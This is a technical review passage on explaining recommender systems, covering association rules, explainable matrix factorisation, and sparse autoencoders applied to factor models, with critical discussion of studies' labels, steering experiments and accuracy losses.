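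Support, confidence and lift measure the strength of a rule. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 lists contain film X, 300 contain film Y and 150 contain both. The rule "if a list contains X, it also contains Y" has a support of 150/1,000, or 15 percent. Its confidence, the share of lists with X that also contain Y, is 150/200, or 75 percent. Its lift is the confidence divided by Y's overall share, 75/30, or 2.5. A lift near 1 would mean that Y often appears with X only because Y is popular.

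Shmaryahu and colleagues report that Peake and Wang's rules covered at most 84 percent of recommendations. Researchers call this share "model fidelity", but it differs from faithfulness as defined in this report. A rule covers a recommendation if it leads to the same film, whether or not X, the film it gives as the reason, affected the model's score. Testing for that effect would require deleting X and running the model again. Accepting weaker rules also raises coverage without making any explanation more accurate.

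The share of recommendations that association rules can explain also depends on the recommender. *Learning Post-Hoc Causal Explanations for Recommendation* (2020) applied such rules to three models that predict a user's next choice. The rules explained significantly more of the recommendations from a model that directly learns which item tends to follow which than from the other two, which are neural networks. The causal method proposed in the same paper could explain almost all the recommendations.

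Shmaryahu and colleagues use complete recommenders in place of rules. A factorisation or a neural network chooses the films, and then six simple methods score each one. The simple methods look at:

- the film's overall popularity
- actors, genres or a director in common with one film the user liked
- actors, genres or a director that recur across all the films the user liked
- a plot description similar to that of a film the user liked
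- how many people watched both this film and one the user liked
- how many people with similar tastes liked the film

If a simple method's score passes a threshold, the system can show that method's reason. Methods other than popularity could explain 65 percent of the recommended films. The researchers set the thresholds by hand and note that the percentage is very sensitive to them.

The test of the system had 207 participants, mostly engineering students. When the explanation was behind a button, participants opened it for only 24 percent of the films. When its opening words were visible, participants opened the rest for 14 percent. In a questionnaire afterwards, they thought it important that an explanation be easy to understand, accurate, convincing and short. The only thing they didn't consider important was a full account of how the system works.

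When participants rated films without seeing any explanations, they gave higher ratings to films that a simple method could have explained by their plot or by similar users, and the lowest ratings to films that none of the methods could explain. This weakens the case for keeping an opaque model, because participants least liked the films that only the opaque model would have recommended. However, they may have given higher ratings to films that resembled ones they already knew, and a recommender that suggested only such films would be less useful.

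### Training a model so that a reason exists

Explainable matrix factorisation falls between the two approaches. In *Explainable Matrix Factorization for Collaborative Filtering*, Abdollahi and Nasraoui (2016) change the training so that the model favours items that will have an explanation, but do not constrain the factors. They developed the idea further in 2017.

The explanation is that similar users have rated the film. For each user, the method finds the k users with the most similar ratings and calculates $W_{ui}$, the share of them who have rated item i. If six of Ana's ten nearest neighbours have rated a film, $W_{ui}$ is 0.6. Shares at or below a chosen threshold count as zero. Training then minimises

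$$\sum_{(u,i)\in\kappa} \Big[ (r_{ui} - p_u \cdot q_i)^2 + \frac{\beta}{2}\big(\lVert p_u \rVert^2 + \lVert q_i \rVert^2\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\, W_{ui}\, \lVert p_u - q_i \rVert^2 \Big]$$

The last term is new. It moves the user's vector and the item's vector closer together when many neighbours have rated the item. Its effect is easier to see if we expand the squared distance:

$$\lVert p_u - q_i \rVert^2 = \lVert p_u \rVert^2 + \lVert q_i \rVert^2 - 2\, p_u \cdot q_i$$

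The term therefore increases the penalty on large values and rewards a higher predicted rating. It does this even if the neighbours hated the film, because $W_{ui}$ depends only on how many of them rated it. It also raises the score of a film that Ana gave one star, which works against the first term.

The factors are no easier to read than before. Rotating the user and item vectors together doesn't change the distances between them, so the new term has the same value for every rotation of the factors. The score is still $p_u \cdot q_i$, so the explanation about neighbours doesn't describe how it is calculated.

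Abdollahi and Nasraoui tested the model on MovieLens 100K with 30 factors and ten neighbours. They counted a recommendation as explainable if at least one of the ten neighbours had rated the film. By that standard, 99.3 percent of recommendations were explainable without the new term, which left almost no room for improvement. With the term at a weight of 0.05, the figure was 99.6 percent. They also measured the share of all explainable items that the model recommended. This share rose from 0.009 to 0.013 as the weight increased from 0.01 to 0.5, but the paper lists a higher value, 0.053, for a weight of zero.

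They correctly report that accuracy hardly changed, but it was poor at every weight, with an RMSE between 1.32 and 1.40. On the same dataset, the one-type version of BSSMF, which predicts the same rating of a film for everyone, had an error of 0.98. The tests used different splits of the data, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the model in this experiment was badly trained. The experiment can't show whether the new term would make a well-trained model less accurate.

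### A second set of units

Since late 2025, researchers have applied a tool from the study of language models to trained factorisations. A sparse autoencoder takes a vector and rewrites it as a combination of a few patterns from a larger set. For an item vector $q_i$,

$$z_i = \max(0,\; W q_i + b), \qquad \tilde q_i = \sum_j z_{ij}\, d_j$$

The encoder first calculates how active each unit is for the item. The decoder then adds up the units' patterns $d_j$, weighted by their activity. Training makes the reconstruction $\tilde q_i$ as close as possible to $q_i$ while keeping most activities at zero, often with an L1 penalty like the one used for sparse factors. The original user and item vectors don't change.

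The score of a factor model then splits into one term per active unit and a remainder:

$$p_u \cdot q_i = \sum_j z_{ij}\,(p_u \cdot d_j) + p_u \cdot (q_i - \tilde q_i)$$

In the first example, Ana's vector was (2, 1), Film 4's was (3, −1) and the score was 5. Suppose two units are active for Film 4, with patterns (1, 0) and (0.6, −0.8) and activities of 2.2 and 1.2. The first contributes 2.2 × 2 = 4.4 and the second 1.2 × 0.4 = 0.48. Together they account for 4.88 of the score, leaving a remainder of 0.12. If the units stand for, say, "space adventure" and "1970s", this is a readable explanation with a known error.

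Rotating the original factors doesn't affect this explanation, because the patterns can rotate with the vectors, which leaves every activity and contribution the same. The units therefore don't depend on the arbitrary axes that made the original factors hard to interpret, although another training run could still find different units.

A reconstruction can be close to the original vector and still change the recommendations. Suppose the error in a film's vector is (0.2, −0.4). Ana's score changes by 2 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.4 = 0. An error of (0.4, 0.2) is exactly the same length but changes her score by a whole star. Arviv, Elisha and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems*, therefore add a second term to the reconstruction loss:

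$$\alpha\, \lVert e - \tilde e \rVert^2 + \beta\, \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{(u,i)\in S} (\hat r_{ui} - \tilde r_{ui})^2$$

Here e is a user or item vector, S is a random sample of user–item pairs, and $\tilde r_{ui}$ is the score calculated from the reconstructed vectors. Training the autoencoder involves backpropagating the error in the score through the recommender, which stays fixed. Without the score-error term, the lists of 30 recommendations matched the original ones poorly. Raising β improved the match, but at high values the gains shrank and more units were active at once, which made the units harder to interpret.

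Arviv and colleagues reconstruct both the user's vector and the item's, so explaining a reconstructed score exactly requires a term for every pair of one active user unit and one active item unit. With five active units on each side, that could be 25 terms.

### The concepts and their names

Arviv and colleagues studied a plain factorisation and a neural recommender on MovieLens 1M and on listening records from Last.FM. For the film models, which had 20 factors, they used only 22 units. They gave the language model GPT-4.5 the items that most activated each unit and asked for a short label if the items shared a theme. They then measured the share of those items whose genre or decade in the dataset matched the label. The table shows part of the results for films.

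| Concept | Factorisation, top 10 | Factorisation, top 50 | Neural, top 10 | Neural, top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy | 100% | 100% | 90% | 66% |
| Horror | 100% | 100% | 90% | 96% |
| Science fiction | 100% | 100% | 70% | 64% |
| 1990s action | 100% | 94% | 100% | 98% |
| Action | 90% | 60% | – | – |
| Crime | 80% | 52% | 50% | 48% |
| Animation | 40% | 48% | 100% | 76% |

Neither the recommender nor the autoencoder had genre information, so the results for horror and science fiction are impressive. The result for comedy is less surprising, because comedies make up a large share of MovieLens. Another unit responded to popular films of any kind, a category that a list of genres would not include. For the music data, there were units for metal, folk, reggae and electronic music.

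In *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*, Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter (2026) trained a 20-factor model on Amazon fashion data covering about 182,000 products, then trained a nested autoencoder with 50 units. The first five units must reconstruct the model's vectors as well as they can by themselves, then the first ten, and so on up to 50. This is meant to make the earlier units represent general concepts and the later ones more specific concepts.

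They measured coherence with a monosemanticity score, which other researchers had developed for images. For unit j, it is the average similarity between pairs of items, with more weight on pairs that both activate the unit strongly:

$$M_j = \frac{\sum_{i<l} z_{ij}\, z_{lj}\, \cos(q_i, q_l)}{\sum_{i<l} z_{ij}\, z_{lj}}$$

The 50 units scored between 0.075 and 0.201. The measure uses the factor model's own vectors, so it shows whether the items are similar in the model, not whether a person would see what they have in common. One unit with a clear theme, women's clothing, had one of the lowest scores. As Steck and colleagues warned about cosines, the similarities can also depend on how training happened to scale the factors.

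The labels need similar caution. Claude Opus 4.5 labelled each unit using the names and categories of its 25 strongest products. The first 22 units all received broad labels such as "Clothing, Shoes & Jewelry", which describes nearly everything in a fashion shop. The instructions were to add a more specific label whenever a broad one resembled an earlier label, and to answer "No clear concept" only if there was no stable theme. As with the five user types in the Mons study, this could make similar units sound more different than they are. Neither Alfasi and colleagues nor Arviv and colleagues asked people to check the labels. *Understanding Internal Representations of Recommendation Models with Sparse Autoencoders* at least adds an automatic check that gives each description a confidence score.

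### Testing against known groups

Sensible labels don't prove that an autoencoder has found the structure the recommender uses. Some research on language models has found that autoencoders with random, untrained patterns can do as well as trained ones. *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes* (Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested the method on shoppers whose interests were already known.

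The researchers defined 75 types of shopper, such as "Coffee Connoisseur" and "Marathon Runner", and gave each of 100,000 simulated users a mixture of two to six. A language model wrote a purchase history to match each mixture. They then trained a neural recommender on these purchases, took its 256-number vector for each user, and tried to recover the mixtures from the vectors.

| Method | Similarity to the true mixtures | Types recovered |
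|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.58 | 97% |
| Independent component analysis | 0.53 | 59% |
| K-means clusters | 0.45 | 52% |
| LDA on the purchases themselves | 0.37 | – |
| Principal component analysis | 0.25 | – |

The best possible linear method would have scored 0.78 for similarity, and the autoencoder achieved about three quarters of that. In a related test on vectors made by averaging product descriptions, autoencoders with random patterns did worse except when the vectors were very short.

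LDA is the only method in the table that fits a readable model directly to the purchases. Its low score suggests that training an opaque model first and decomposing it afterwards can recover people's interests better than training a readable model directly. This is surprising, because the simulated purchases were generated in almost the way LDA assumes. But this is only one simulation, and it didn't include a modern constrained recommender. Kozaczuk and colleagues also tried nonnegative factorisation, but they applied it to the opaque vectors after shifting them to remove negative values, which is very different from factorising the purchases.

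The test also showed that the autoencoder, which had 300 units for 75 types, often split one type over several units. This can be hard to see from the units' names. In the test with averaged descriptions, the typical unit had a correlation of only about 0.35 with the type it matched best. Merging units with similar patterns raised this to about 0.70 for vectors of 128 numbers. An explanation based on the original units might therefore list the same interest several times.

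Naming the units also makes people easier to search for. In a test on real Amazon purchases, a language model matched plain-language queries to the named units, and the system ranked users by how active those units were. For queries about new parents and recent movers, people who had reported those events in a survey were 5.3 times as common among the top-ranked users as among users in general. Kozaczuk and colleagues warn that naming the units makes it easier to infer sensitive facts about people, but add that it also lets a company find and remove the units that reveal those facts, which is much harder when the information is spread over unnamed factors.

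### Steering the recommendations

If a unit represents a concept, changing its activity should change the recommendations in a predictable way. Arviv and colleagues increased one unit in Bob Dylan's vector and moved him into the top 30 recommendations for people who listened mainly to metal, pop or electronic music. This shows that the unit affects the rankings, but also how a company could promote an artist to people who have shown no interest in them. An explanation based on the altered unit would then present the company's decision to promote Dylan as a quality of his music.

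Alfasi and colleagues chose six units associated with women's fashion and multiplied their activity by 1.5 or 0.5 for 50 users, with 50 recommendations per user.

| | Women's products | Men's products | Overlap with the original list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 53% | 31% | 100% |
| Units increased | 54% | 30% | 97% |
| Units reduced | 52% | 32% | 97% |

The study describes this as evidence of a controllable gender axis. The changes are in the expected directions, but one percentage point is half a product in a list of 50. Larger increases had a steadily larger effect. The study didn't test six randomly chosen units for comparison, so changing other units might cause a similar small shift.

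Spišák, Peška and colleagues (2026), in *From Knots to Knobs*, steered a different kind of recommender. They inserted an autoencoder into ELSA, the model from the section on sparse factors that represents users as sums of item vectors, and into the neural recommender MultVAE. They used the tags that MovieLens users had given to films to find a unit for each concept. To steer a user towards unit j, they scale the user's activities so that they sum to one and then calculate

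$$\tilde z_u = (1-\alpha)\, z_u + \alpha\, \text{onehot}(j)$$

where onehot(j) is 1 for unit j and 0 for every other unit. A weight of 0.15 therefore keeps 85 percent of the person's profile. For a user who liked classic Hollywood films and musicals, boosting the "love story" unit brought in *Titanic*, but also *Casablanca* and *The Sound of Music*, which suit the user's existing taste.

They also tested steering on users in general. For each user, they picked the tag that stood out most in the films they had hidden and treated it as the user's request. Mild steering of ELSA gave relevant recommendations with more films of the requested kind. Steering worked better with the unit that best represented the tag than with the unit most exclusive to it, because the exclusive unit boosted only some of the films. With MultVAE, steering by the most representative unit failed completely because many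 tags shared the same unit.

The tags with the most specific units were names such as Quentin Tarantino, James Bond and the Coen brothers. Vague tags such as "boring" activated many units. In one ELSA version, 834 of the 8,192 units were the best match for at least one tag, so most units had no obvious label.

### What the reconstruction loses

Spišák and colleagues also give the clearest figures on accuracy. They limited each user to a fixed number of active units, passed the reconstructed vector back to the recommender, and compared the results with those of the unmodified model. On MovieLens 25M, ELSA with 1,024 factors kept 87 percent of its nDCG@20 with eight active units. With 32, it kept 94 percent of its nDCG@20 and 95 percent of its recall@20. Training the autoencoder to preserve the vectors' direction and ignore their length raised both figures to 97 percent.

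MultVAE lost more accuracy than ELSA, and training for direction alone made MultVAE much less accurate. ELSA relies on the angles between vectors, but MultVAE also depends on their lengths. Spišák and colleagues expect the method to work for factorisations that rank by angle but haven't tested any.

The other studies don't answer the question. Alfasi and colleagues report a recall@10 of 0.0059 for their nested autoencoder and 0.0057 for an ordinary one, but give no result for the original factorisation. The 87.5 percent overlap they report is also between the two autoencoders' lists. Arviv and colleagues compare the reconstructed lists with the original ones but don't test either on the held-out items. Kozaczuk and colleagues recover 96 to 97 percent of the variation in users' vectors on MovieLens 1M, with about 80 active units per user, but don't measure how the reconstruction affects the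 recommendations.

An explanation can leave out a substantial part of the model's vectors even when most of the accuracy is kept. With 32 active units and the standard loss, the average cosine between ELSA's original and reconstructed vectors was 0.90. At that cosine, even a reconstruction of the best possible length misses a part about 0.44 times as long as the original vector. Most of the missing part must have little effect on which films reach the top 20, but it could matter a lot for a particular user's recommendation.

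### Comparison with sparsity during training

A company using an autoencoder can rank items with the original vectors and use the units only for explanations. This preserves all the accuracy but leaves part of the score unexplained. The company can instead rank items with the reconstructed vectors. The units then account for the whole score, apart from a constant for each item, but the recommendations become less accurate. The second option is consistent with Rudin's argument, because the explanation is complete only when the readable calculation replaces the original one.

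The second option can also be compared with a model that is sparse from the start. Vančura and colleagues trained a sparse version of ELSA, while Spišák and colleagues made an ordinary ELSA sparse after training. In both cases, the first column gives the maximum number of factors or units that can contribute to a score.

| Nonzero entries or active units | nDCG kept, sparse during training | nDCG kept, sparse afterwards |
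|---|---|---|
| 32 | 96% | 94–97% |
| 8 | 88% | 87% |

The losses in recommendation quality are almost the same. The first study used MovieLens 20M and lists of 100 films, and the second used MovieLens 25M and lists of 20, so differences of a few points mean little. For this type of recommender, there is no sign that adding sparsity afterwards is much worse than training with it. The same may not be true of other constraints. For example, an autoencoder's units are not ratings or shares, so they don't describe types of user as the factors in BSSMF do.

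The studies don't compare the resources the two approaches require. With an autoencoder, the company doesn't have to retrain the recommender, but it does have to train and maintain a second model and update it whenever the recommender changes. Either way, someone has to name the factors or units, and both versions of ELSA had thousands of them.

It is also too early to say which approach gives people better control. Raising a unit by one, like moving a slider in TagMF, changes an item's score by a fixed amount that an engineer can calculate in advance. In both cases the change also affects related items the user may not have had in mind. Loepp and colleagues tested their sliders with users and got mixed results, but none of the four autoencoder studies that examined units in detail let users try the controls.
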